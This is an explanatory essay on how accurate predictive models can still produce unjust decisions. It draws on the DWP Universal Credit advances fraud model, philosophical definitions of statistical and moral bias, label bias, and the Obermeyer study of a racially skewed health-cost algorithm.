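# Statistical bias and moral bias in algorithmic decisions: how accurate models can reproduce inequality

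## How a decision system learns from past records

In algorithmic decision-making, an institution uses a computer model to predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan or commit another offence, and uses that prediction to decide how to treat them. Banks, courts, hospitals, police forces and welfare agencies all do this. Developers usually fit the model's rules to records of earlier cases rather than writing them by hand, so the model carries forward whatever patterns those records contain. When the results fall harder on one group than on another, critics usually call the system biased. They may mean that its predictions are systematically wrong or that its decisions break a moral principle. A model that closely matches its data can still help an institution treat people unjustly.

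People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, may wait weeks for their first payment. Those who can't cover their bills in the meantime can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance, which it later deducts from their benefit. According to the fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. Some requests are fraudulent, so a machine learning model scores each request before payment and an official checks those with high scores. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), which reconstructs the system's history from 51 freedom of information requests, dates its launch to May 2022.

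The check is a review by a member of staff, not a criminal inquiry. The department stated in a written answer on 22 October 2026 that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). But it is extending the general approach, and in November 2026 it was testing another model to help pick Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

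### From past claims to a flag

The target is what the decision-maker wants to know, which for DWP is whether each request is fraudulent. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) sets out the official definition of benefit fraud, which has two parts: the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and there is a suspicion of fraudulent intent. Without that suspicion, the same inaccuracy or omission counts as "claimant error". The paperwork alone therefore can't show whether a request is fraudulent, because someone has to judge the claimant's state of mind.

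The model therefore trains on a label, a recorded quantity used in place of the target. In a heavily redacted data protection assessment, DWP described training the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged to be advances fraud or not. The label is the investigator's finding, which can be wrong.

The input variables are the facts the department holds about a request when it arrives. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a technical record of December 2025 that is separate from the fairness assessment of the same title, describes them only as "claim characteristics". They might include the age of the bank account or whether other claims share the address, but this is a guess. DWP withholds the architecture and the training data under the law-enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act because it is concerned that fraudsters would use the details to manipulate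 the system.

The general method is no secret. Suppose an agency has records of 100,000 past requests, each with its input variables and its label. Developers might put 80,000 of them into a training set, the cases from which the model learns, and lay the other 20,000 aside as a test set, on which they will measure how well it performs on cases it has not met. In one of the simplest kinds of model, logistic regression, each input variable has a weight. The program multiplies every input by its weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

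score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of −2.2 gives a score of 10%. An input that adds 1.35 to that total raises the score to 30%. At the start, the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are worthless. The program compares each score in the training set with its label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this until the gap stops shrinking. More elaborate models replace the weighted sum with something more flexible, but they also fit their scores to labels. Because the labels are investigators' findings rather than fraud itself, a model can use any combination of inputs that correlates with those findings, whether or not it had anything to do with causing the fraud.

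The trained model turns the inputs from each new request into a score, which DWP treats as the probability that the request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a threshold go to an official, as the legal magazine Counsel describes. The official looks at all the available information and approves or declines the advance, without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent the case. DWP also sends officials a random selection of low-scoring requests, partly so that they cannot assume every case they receive is suspicious. For claimants whom the model flagged and an official then approved, the median wait in 2024–25 was one day longer than for people whose requests went through without review. A claimant whom the official refuses can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end the underlying benefit claim.

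### A thousand requests

How good such a model is depends heavily on what one counts, which is easier to see in an invented example than in the real figures. In the example, 1,000 people each ask for an advance, and 100 of the requests are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of a group in which the outcome occurs, is therefore 10%. The model flags 150 requests, of which 75 are fraudulent and 75 are legitimate. Of the 850 it does not flag, 25 are fraudulent and 825 are legitimate.

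The model has sorted 75 + 825 = 900 requests correctly, so its accuracy is 90%, but half of its flags (75 out of 150) are wrong. Its false negative rate, the share of real cases that it misses, is 25 out of 100, or 25%. Its false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom it wrongly flags, is 75 out of 900, or 8.3%. Public arguments about these systems often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. Both count the same 75 people, but the first is a fraction of everyone without the outcome and the second is a fraction of everyone flagged.

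A model that flagged no requests would also be 90% accurate, since 900 of the 1,000 are legitimate. Calling a model "accurate" therefore means little without specifying the measure.

Moving the threshold changes all the figures together. Here is the same invented model with the cut-off in four places:

| Requests flagged | Frauds caught | Legitimate requests flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
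|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 60 | 45 | 15 | 55% | 1.7% | 93% |
| 150 | 75 | 75 | 25% | 8.3% | 90% |
| 300 | 90 | 210 | 10% | 23.3% | 78% |

The most accurate setting misses more than half of the fraud. The setting that catches nearly all of it is the least accurate, and sends 210 honest people for a check. An agency's choice of setting should depend on how bad a missed fraud is compared with a needless check.

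Calibration is a property of a model's scores that doesn't depend on any threshold. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the people scored at 30% have the outcome. In the table, lowering the cut-off raises the number of flagged requests from 60 to 150. Of the 90 added requests, 30 are fraudulent, so a calibrated model would have given those 90 an average score of about 33%. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave all thousand people a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but useless for choosing whom to check.

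For the real system, most of these numbers are missing. DWP compares the share of flagged requests that officials confirm as fraudulent with the share in a random sample. For 2024–25 the first was 2.9 times the second, so the model finds fraud better than chance. (The department says the sample combines high-scoring and low-scoring requests "in equal proportions". This must mean the same fraction of each, or that the sample is reweighted later, because in a half-and-half mix the ratio could not exceed 2.) In the invented example the ratio is 5, since half of the flags are correct and the base rate is one in ten. But a ratio of 2.9 could mean that 29% of flags are correct and the base rate is 10%, or that only 2.9% are correct and the base rate is 1%, in which case nearly all flagged claimants would be wrongly flagged.

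The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests, its most senior civil servant told MPs (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Schofield wrote that officials had refused around 7,000 requests over three years that the model had identified as high-risk. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number of claims scored at almost a million a year. If that volume held throughout, officials refused about one request in 400. The true base rate of fraud is presumably higher, because the model misses some fraud and DWP has other controls. Still, when an outcome is this rare, a model could be 98 or 99% accurate overall without detecting any fraud.

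An agency can also calculate each measure separately for different groups. The most important groups in law are those that share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex for which the law restricts treating people differently. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine. DWP could test its model only for age, because too few flagged claimants had answered the optional questions about the others. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but a flag on the older group was only 0.58 times as likely to end in a refusal. The department accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for some age groups and said it would retrain the model. It also judged concerns about discrimination "minimal", citing the human check and the short delay.

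### Agreement with the records

A flexible model can memorise its training cases, including their quirks, and then do badly on new ones. Developers check for this with a test set of cases that were left out of training. But the test set normally comes from the same records as the training set, often by a random split, and its labels have the same origin, so the test measures how closely the model's outputs match those records.

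A model tested on past records is like a pupil marked against a faulty answer key, who gets the best mark by reproducing the faults. If investigators had tended to mistake some kind of honest but untidy request for fraud, the mistake would appear in both the training records and the test records. A model that learned the mistake would score well on the test, and one that avoided it would score worse. DWP's data protection assessment lists a risk that the historic data contain "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes". DWP's visible response was extensive testing by staff. That helps only if something in the tests comes from outside the records, because more cases from the same source cannot reveal an error that they all share.

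Live monitoring is a better check, but an incomplete one. In DWP's fairness statistics, a flag counts as correct if the official refuses payment. Officials don't see the score, which removes the worry that they might refuse a request because a computer picked it out. They also review some randomly chosen low-scoring cases, which gives the department some view of what the model misses. But the standard is still officials' judgement, and they may well interpret an awkward claim in much the same way as the investigators whose findings trained the model.

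### Prediction and decision

So far, "the system" has meant everything from the inputs to the official's desk. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, divides it into a predictive model and a decision function. The predictive model takes the input variables and returns a probability. The decision function takes that probability, and perhaps the inputs as well, and returns an action, given some ranking of how good or bad the possible results are. For Beigang, a decision can be wise, fair or worthwhile, but calling it accurate is a category mistake because accuracy is a property of predictions.

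The threshold for checking an advance depends on how the department values the costs involved. The average advance in 2024–25 was about £570. If a fraudulent advance loses the whole sum, a check always catches the fraud, and a check costs £57 in staff time and delay to the claimant, then checking is worthwhile when the probability of fraud times £570 exceeds £57, which means a score above 10%. Someone else in the department might argue that a day without money is serious for a person with no food at home, and put the cost at £171. The threshold would then rise to 30%, and fewer people would be checked even though the predictions hadn't changed.

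Either the model or the decision rule can therefore be wrong while the other is sound. *From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022), a paper in sociological theory, gives the example of a bank that lends to the applicants with the best predicted chance of repaying. The paper treats that rule as defensible because good payers deserve credit, but the loans will still go to the wrong people if the model underestimates women's chances. Conversely, an agency with perfectly calibrated scores could refuse, without review, every request with a predicted chance of fraud above 30%. At the cut-off, it would turn away seven honest claimants for every three dishonest ones.

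The paper claims that the prediction step leaves little room for moral debate, since predictions should be as close to the truth as possible for everyone. That seems too quick, because someone has already chosen what to predict and which records count as the truth about it, and those choices affect people too. The division between prediction and decision is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't explain how a model can match its records very closely and still lead to decisions that wrong people. If the fault does not show up in the measures of accuracy, it must lie in the records, in the society they correctly describe, or in how the institution uses the prediction.

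## Statistical bias and moral bias

According to the Dutch project Combatting Bias, "bias" entered English in the 1570s from the game of bowls, in which the balls were weighted on one side so that they rolled in a curve. The sense of prejudice came later. People still use the word both ways when they argue about algorithms. Someone who calls a fraud model biased may mean that its estimates are consistently too high or too low, or that it leads officials to treat some claimants unjustly. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (2026) separates these meanings and adds a harmless one, in which a satnav is biased towards a particular route.

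### Estimates that miss in one direction

An estimator is a rule for turning data into an estimate of some unknown quantity. Its statistical bias is the expected value of the estimate minus the true value:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

The expected value, written E, is the average the rule would give over many repetitions with fresh data. Suppose 10% of all requests for an advance are fraudulent. An agency draws 50 at random, an investigator who makes no mistakes checks them, and the agency uses the share of frauds as its estimate. One sample might contain three frauds (6%) and another seven (14%), but the expected value is 10%, the true rate, so the bias is zero.

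Now suppose the investigator recognises only four in every five frauds and never mistakes an honest request for a fraud. The expected estimate is 0.8 × 10% = 8%, and the bias is 8 − 10 = −2 percentage points. Drawing 5,000 requests instead of 50 would reduce the scatter, but the estimates would still centre on 8% rather than the true 10%.

Statisticians sometimes choose a biased estimator on purpose. A local office with only 20 requests could estimate its fraud rate from those requests alone. This estimate is unbiased, but it will typically miss the true rate of 10% by about 6.7 points. If the office averages its own rate with a national rate of 12%, the expected value becomes 11%, a bias of +1 point, but the scatter halves to about 3.4 points. The typical error is the square root of (bias² + scatter²), which comes to 3.5 points, just over half the error of the unbiased estimate.

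Whether a model is statistically biased depends on the quantity it is meant to estimate. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, use the example of a university that predicts which students will succeed, and they count predictions as statistically biased if those predictions systematically depart from past records. By that measure, a model that learns from the forgetful investigator's records above and predicts 8% is unbiased about the label, because 8% is the rate in the records. It is still biased about the target, actual fraud, because its estimate is 2 percentage points too low.

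An average can also hide errors that cancel out. If the true rate is 10% in each of two equally large groups, and a model gives one group an average score of 12% and the other 8%, its overall bias is zero, even though it overstates the first group's risk and understates the second's.

### Deviation from a standard

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) define bias as deviation from a standard, which covers the word's different meanings. The bias is statistical if the standard is the true value of something in a population, moral if it is a moral norm, and legal if it is a law. The same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another.

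Danks and London use the sex ratio in two American professions as an example. Women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both professions had a different sex ratio from the population. The percentages alone don't show whether either profession is morally biased, because that depends on why the ratio is so lopsided and on what a just distribution of jobs would look like. But Danks and London suggest that the engineering figure is better evidence of discrimination, because women in these professions have a history of facing it and men do not.

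On this approach, moral bias is a systematic deviation of a judgment or decision from a stated moral principle. The word "systematic" comes from Fazelpour and Danks and excludes the occasional unlucky decision. They count deviations in an algorithm's impact as well as its output, so the same code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

Danks and London name five sources of bias, of which training data is the most familiar. If developers train a self-driving car only in Pittsburgh, it may learn local driving customs that don't hold elsewhere in the United States. The car would then be biased for its intended purpose of driving nationwide, even if it were an unbiased model of driving in Pittsburgh.

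Another source of bias is what they call algorithmic focus, the choice of which information the model uses. Suppose the law forbids lenders to consider a variable that helps predict repayment. The model must then deviate from either the legal standard by using the variable or the statistical standard by ignoring it, and better engineering cannot remove that choice.

Bias can also come from the processing itself, as with the local office's averaged estimate. Danks and London describe a weapon with an ethical regulator that stops it from firing near a protected historical site, even when its targeting calculations alone would favour a shot. The designers added the regulator to make the weapon's decisions deviate from those of a neutral algorithm.

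The remaining sources of bias lie in how people use a system. One is transfer to a new context, as when a rural clinic adopts software built for a research hospital. The patients are different, so the estimates will probably be inaccurate, and if the software assumes the hospital's resources, the clinic may also allocate care badly. The other is misinterpretation. A surveillance program might give each person a "surveillance value", which could mean the chance that they are doing something suspicious now, their resemblance to past offenders, or uncertainty about who they are. An operator who mistakes one meaning for another may watch the wrong people, even if the number is correct.

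The list is useful because each source calls for a different response. New data won't help an operator who misreads the output, for example. Danks and London don't claim the list is complete, and it has no separate category for the choice of what to predict. Fazelpour and Danks put that choice first in their later account. A university could define success by grades, salary after graduation or the prestige of a student's employer. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades will disadvantage them more than one that predicts second-year grades.

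### Skewing the data on purpose

Danks and London also describe a case in which developers might deliberately train on unrepresentative data. An algorithm will help allocate health care, and its decisions will shape the future population. If the present distribution is unjust, a model that reproduces it will help keep it in place. The developers might therefore train the model on data that reflect the distribution they want, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

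The original case is abstract, so this example and its numbers are invented. A clinic has 100 places for a course of treatment and gives them to the patients most likely to complete it. Better-off patients complete it 80% of the time. Poorer patients complete it 50% of the time because many can't get time off work. If the clinic uses an accurate model, all the places go to better-off patients. If the developers alter the training data so that both groups appear to complete treatment 80% of the time, the model no longer separates them, and each group gets about half the places if equal numbers apply. The estimate for poorer patients is now 30 percentage points too high, but the allocation meets a principle of equal access.

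The altered model also predicts 80 completed courses, when the clinic will get only 65, 40 from the better-off patients and 25 from the poorer ones. The clinic could instead have kept the accurate estimates and changed its allocation rule, reserving half the places for each group. It would then have known that equal access would mean 15 fewer completed courses, and that evening appointments might recover some of them. The case therefore shows that reducing moral bias can increase statistical bias, but it is a weaker argument for distorting the estimates, at least where the institution can change its decision rule.

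The two kinds of bias can combine in four ways:

| | Statistically unbiased | Statistically biased |
|---|---|---|
| **Not morally biased** | A university accurately predicts which students will struggle and offers them extra teaching. | A clinic trains its model on deliberately altered data, and poorer patients get an equal share of places. |
| **Morally biased** | The university uses equally accurate predictions to reject applicants whose low chances are due to racism on its own campus. | A rural clinic uses a research hospital's software, which misjudges its patients and resources and leads it to neglect people in need. |

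The moral verdicts in the table depend on assumed principles. For the clinics, the principle is that access to care should not depend on wealth or location. For the university, it is that an institution should not turn people away because of a wrong it does to them. The university case adapts an example from Fazelpour and Danks, who point out that if racism on a campus holds minority students back, the records will correctly show them succeeding less often. A standard learning algorithm will then predict lower chances of success for the next cohort of minority students, and those predictions may well come true. Testing the predictions for accuracy can't show whether the university uses them to offer teaching or to reject applicants.

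### Rival definitions

Not everyone accepts a definition of bias that leaves open whether bias is bad. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) includes a case that illustrates the disagreement. Dr R admits students to a graduate programme in mathematics using only standardised test scores, and avoids information about applicants' sex. Mary has a low score, so Dr R rejects her. Suppose that women tend to score lower because they have less access to test preparation. Is Dr R's method biased against women?

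Danks and London would ask which standard the method is being judged against. If the scores predict success in mathematics equally well for men and women, the method has no statistical bias. It has a moral bias if the relevant principle forbids excluding women because of unequal opportunities earlier in life, but not if the principle requires only that Dr R apply the same test to everyone.

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Friedman and Nissenbaum called a computer system biased only if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, which includes denying someone a good on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. By this definition, Dr R's method would be biased only if relying on the scores is unfair. The definition is close to ordinary speech, but people must decide whether a system is unfair before they can call it biased, and they cannot describe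 the clinic's altered data as a bias worth having.

Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, also makes badness part of the definition of bias, but allows exceptions. An objectionable bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, meaning one that really binds us. A coin is biased in a separate, non-pejorative sense, because it departs only from a standard of correctness. A critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the counterexample of a basketball referee who always misjudges the same kind of collision, but does so equally for both teams. The referee departs systematically from the rules, yet seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly generally answers such cases by saying that the account sharpens the ordinary concept and need not match it in borderline cases. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that distinguishing the two senses does not rescue the account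 from its counterexamples.

The referee example is also a problem for Danks and London's broad definition of bias. A model that overstates everyone's risk by 5 points is statistically biased, though it favours nobody. An agency that is equally rude to every claimant systematically violates a principle of respect, and calling that moral bias sounds odd. The definition stretches the usual meaning of the word, but this matters little for arguments about inequality, in which some group always fares worse.

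Johnson has defended a neutral account, in which a bias is an assumption that lets a mind or machine settle on one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision assumes that light comes from above, which is usually right, and a learning algorithm with no such assumptions couldn't predict anything about new cases. On this account, Dr R's method can be biased against women even though Dr R never learns who is a woman. If discrimination in the wider society explains both the low scores and the resulting rejections, the method has the same effect as a stereotype. Johnson accepts that the account still needs a separate theory of which biases are bad.

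The philosopher Robert Nozick made a different distinction in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). First-level bias is applying a standard unevenly, as when a bank asks only one group for proof of income. Second-level bias is choosing a standard partly because it would exclude or harm a group. Nozick's example was graduate admissions at Berkeley, where a statistical study had found that women were less likely to get in overall, although individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rate. In a hypothetical case, one department admits 60% of both men and women, and another admits 20% of both. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first and the rest to the second, 52 men get in. If 100 women apply in the opposite proportions, only 28 get in.

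Neither department has applied its standard unevenly. But Nozick asked why some departments had so few places per applicant, and imagined that a university might have underfunded the ones that attracted women. He did not claim that Berkeley had done this, and the admissions figures alone couldn't show whether it had.

Dr R has no first-level bias, and has second-level bias only if someone picked the test to keep women out. Requiring that motive seriously restricts the second category. Many institutions have standards that nobody designed to exclude anyone but that still pass on the effects of earlier discrimination, and Nozick's two categories miss them. Danks and London's definition covers these standards because it doesn't depend on motive, which makes it more useful for studying accurate models.

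### Whether an algorithm can be biased

In June 2020 a picture circulated online showing how software for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. The developers had trained this system mainly on pictures of white people, and LeCun said that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, treats his reply as an example of a popular view among AI researchers, that data or people are to blame and never the algorithm, because the algorithm is only mathematics.

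Stinson's answer begins with the meaning of "algorithm". Computer scientists usually mean a set of rules for a particular task, and rules that suit one task can be unfair in another, unlike sums such as 2 + 2 = 4. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, and then took too long to hire enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson points out that correcting the data could not have prevented this, because the list of names was already accurate.

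Someone who agrees with LeCun could reply that people chose the rule, so the bias was theirs. Stinson answers by separating where in a system the bias is located from who is responsible for it. A bias can be located in the rules even if nobody meant any harm, and finding it there doesn't excuse whoever wrote them. Given this distinction, much of the dispute is about words, but a practical disagreement remains over whether better data would be enough.

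Developers commonly build a model to be right as often as possible overall, which favours large groups. For example, in a population of 900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority, one model might be right about 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority, or 855 + 60 = 915 people. Another might be right about 92% and 85%, or 828 + 85 = 913 people. A developer who maximises overall accuracy would pick the first model, which gets two more people right in total but is wrong about 40 people in the minority instead of 15.

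In 2020, after the pandemic forced Britain to cancel its A-level school-leaving exams, the authorities used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades to the pattern of earlier years. According to Stinson, if no student at a school had ever earned an A*, the algorithm could not predict one for anybody there, however good their own record. Students at private schools gained on average, and those at state schools in poor neighbourhoods lost. The developers had every school's past results, and Stinson thinks exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. The fault was in tying each student so closely to their school's history, which a larger or cleaner dataset would not have fixed.

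Fazelpour and Danks address a version of the same objection that compares algorithms to hammers, which are not biased even though people can use them in biased ways. They reply that developers optimise a predictive model for some measure of success, and so build in a judgment about which results matter most. This reply is more convincing than saying that algorithms have values of their own. Investigators can also use it to examine which measure the developers chose and for whom it works badly.

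### Whose principle?

Danks and London hold that "moral bias" is an empty phrase until somebody names a principle. They call the bare accusation of bias "uninformative", because it leaves out the standard, the size of the deviation and whether the deviation is objectionable. For example, a self-driving car that protects its passengers at the expense of people on the street is morally biased if every life should count equally, but not if a car may give its passengers special weight.

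Statistical bias also depends on a standard, since whether the car from Pittsburgh is biased depends on where its makers mean to sell it. If two people agree that they are estimating the fraud rate among all requests, evidence can in principle settle whether an estimate is biased. With moral bias, two people can agree that a lending rule departs from a principle of equal outcomes and still disagree about whether anyone should follow that principle. Naming the principle lets people check a claim of moral bias, but almost any decision deviates from some principle, so showing a deviation gives no reason to change anything until someone has also defended the principle.

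*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (*Bioethics*, 2025) raises a more troubling objection. It opens with a bank whose algorithm approves loans less often for members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. The algorithm predicts repayment accurately, but its use widens the racial wealth gap. Campaigners and regulators who call it biased are telling the bank to change something. The paper argues that people exercising this kind of power may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it, because otherwise they are imposing their will on a moral equal.

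A disagreement is reasonable only if it would survive flawless reasoning by people with equally good evidence and adequate moral motives. The paper holds that, even by this strict standard, egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, can reasonably disagree with people who care only that everyone has enough, or with libertarians, who object only to force and fraud. When reasonable theories conflict, the least demanding one takes precedence.

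In one example, trained staff screening for diabetic eye disease detect 90% of serious cases, while an algorithm detects 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. Both groups do better than before, but the first now does worse than the second. An egalitarian will object to this inequality, but someone who cares about sufficient care may not, so under this test nobody should publicly label the algorithm biased. If the algorithm detected only 89% of cases in the first group, using it on everyone would push that group below the existing standard of care, which would be wrong under all the theories.

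One objection to libertarianism is that it is so permissive that nothing would count as biased, not even a lender's algorithm that rejects black applicants and accepts white ones with the same risk. The paper replies that libertarianism is a theory of when force is justified, and a libertarian can think such a lender does wrong while opposing a law against it. That seems right for open discrimination. For neutral rules with unequal effects, the paper relies on particular features of each case, such as wealth that goes back to slavery, or a hiring test so poor that it cheats the shareholders. These are weak grounds, and they will not always be available.

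The paper's final definition has three conditions. An algorithm is biased against a group if it is less accurate for that group, if using it violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and if nobody could reasonably deny that its users caused the violation by shirking their responsibilities. Under the first condition, the bank's algorithm is not biased if it is equally accurate for both groups, whether or not the lending is just. Yet the paper also regards the literacy tests that once kept black Americans from voting as plainly wrong, and they would have been wrong even if they had measured everyone's literacy equally well. Because the definition requires unequal accuracy, it cannot be a neutral test of whether accurate predictions can be unjust.

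Under the paper's standard, critics must show that no reasonable person could reject their demand, and an institution may carry on unless they succeed. But a state agency that delays a payment because of a risk score also exercises power over people who may reasonably object. If power needs a public justification, the agency seems to owe one too.

The objection remains sound as a warning against treating "biased" as a verdict that everyone must accept. It is much weaker against someone who says that a lending pattern departs from a named principle, because that claim describes the pattern and leaves the bank free to reject the principle. The paper itself exempts ordinary moral debate from its requirement. Benton, in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, criticises an earlier proposal to manage bias through public reason and argues that a society's implicit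 moral assumptions need to be audited. Everyone might assume, for instance, that a lender owes nothing to applicants whose poverty has unjust causes. A defender of the *Bioethics* paper could answer that it counts only views that would survive flawless reasoning. But nobody can observe which views those are, and the only way to find out is to argue about the principles themselves.

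## Labels that misrecord events or measure the wrong thing

Some unfair decisions rest on a factual error that the usual accuracy figures can't show. The model predicts its label well, but the label differs from the target it is meant to measure, and by more for one group than for another. Researchers often call this label bias. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "target variable bias".

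### Events that nobody records

Suppose an agency records an offence only when somebody detects it, and never records one that didn't happen. Then:

recorded rate = true rate × detection rate

In a hypothetical town, 10% of the people in each of two groups, A and B, commit a certain offence. Inspectors detect 30% of the offences in group A and 15% of those in group B. The records therefore show a rate of 10% × 30% = 3% in group A and 10% × 15% = 1.5% in group B. A model that fits the records perfectly will rate people in group A as twice as risky, although both groups offend at the same rate.

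A test set drawn from the same records can't reveal the error, because it also shows rates of 3% and 1.5%, so the model will look calibrated in both groups. A model that gave everyone the true figure of 10% would appear to overstate the risk more than threefold in group A and more than sixfold in group B, and the developers would probably reject it.

The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate, and both are unknown. A recorded rate of 3% could mean a true rate of 10% with 30% detection, or 6% with 50% detection. Unequal detection can also hide a real difference between groups. If 20% of group B offended and 15% of them were detected, its recorded rate would also be 3%, and the groups would look alike.

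The harm depends on how the agency uses the scores. If inspectors detected 30% of offences in both groups, the model would understate everyone's risk but still treat the groups alike. That may be good enough for an agency that checks the thousand people with the highest scores, but an agency that checks everyone above a fixed probability would check too few people.

Giving the model more information can make its predictions worse. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart would score everyone at 2.25%, which is too low but correctly equal. If an input revealed the group, the model would fit the records better but wrongly give the groups different scores. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a label is biased, removing some inputs can improve predictions of the true target. Developers who keep adding inputs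 until the test score stops rising may therefore be making those predictions less accurate.

### Spending in place of illness

A label can also accurately record the wrong quantity. The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose who gets them.

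Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes, a combination outsiders rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

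The algorithm took in a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It used these to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

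The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so checking the model against its label would have revealed little wrong. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with equal scores, they found that black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same chance of help. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia among black patients than among white patients with the same score.

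The reason was that the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 a year less. The gap was $1,144 after also accounting for which conditions they had. The system spent less on specialists and inpatient surgery for black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance can't explain this, since everyone in the study was insured. Drawing on earlier work, the researchers suggest several possible causes: transport, demands from jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive black patients. In one earlier trial, black patients randomly assigned to black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. The researchers couldn't tell from the hospital data how much each cause contributed.

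This is the same problem as with the town's offence records. Spending is roughly a patient's need multiplied by the share of that need the health system meets, and that share was lower for black patients. The algorithm therefore had almost no statistical bias as an estimate of spending but a large bias as an estimate of need.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to gauge the size of the effect. They replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

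They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table gives results for the top 3% of scores in the third of the sample held out from training.

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
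| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of black patients. It also made the model better at finding sick patients and worse at finding expensive ones. The increase was much smaller than in the simulation, presumably partly because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a working model has to predict. The simulation's figure of 46.5% measures how far the original scores departed from need and is not a forecast of what a new label would achieve.

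These programmes are partly meant to save money, but according to Obermeyer and colleagues, they do not reduce costs overall. They work mainly by preventing medical crises, so even an insurer interested only in money would have had reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total spending. If an insurer did want to predict total spending, then the model was accurate about its target, and the objection is a moral one, that extra care should go to the sickest people.

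Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but they corrected little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and by the paper's test the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

### What happened after 2019

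The researchers contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and also found that black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores, a difference of 48,772 conditions. A trial label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. At that point, the improved version was planned for a future release.

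The company was less accommodating in public. On 25 October 2019 two New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. According to Government Technology, UnitedHealth answered that the research had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but predicting cost was also the source of the problem. According to Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems choose patients using many facts besides cost. The enrolment figures did not show those other facts making a difference, which weakens this defence.

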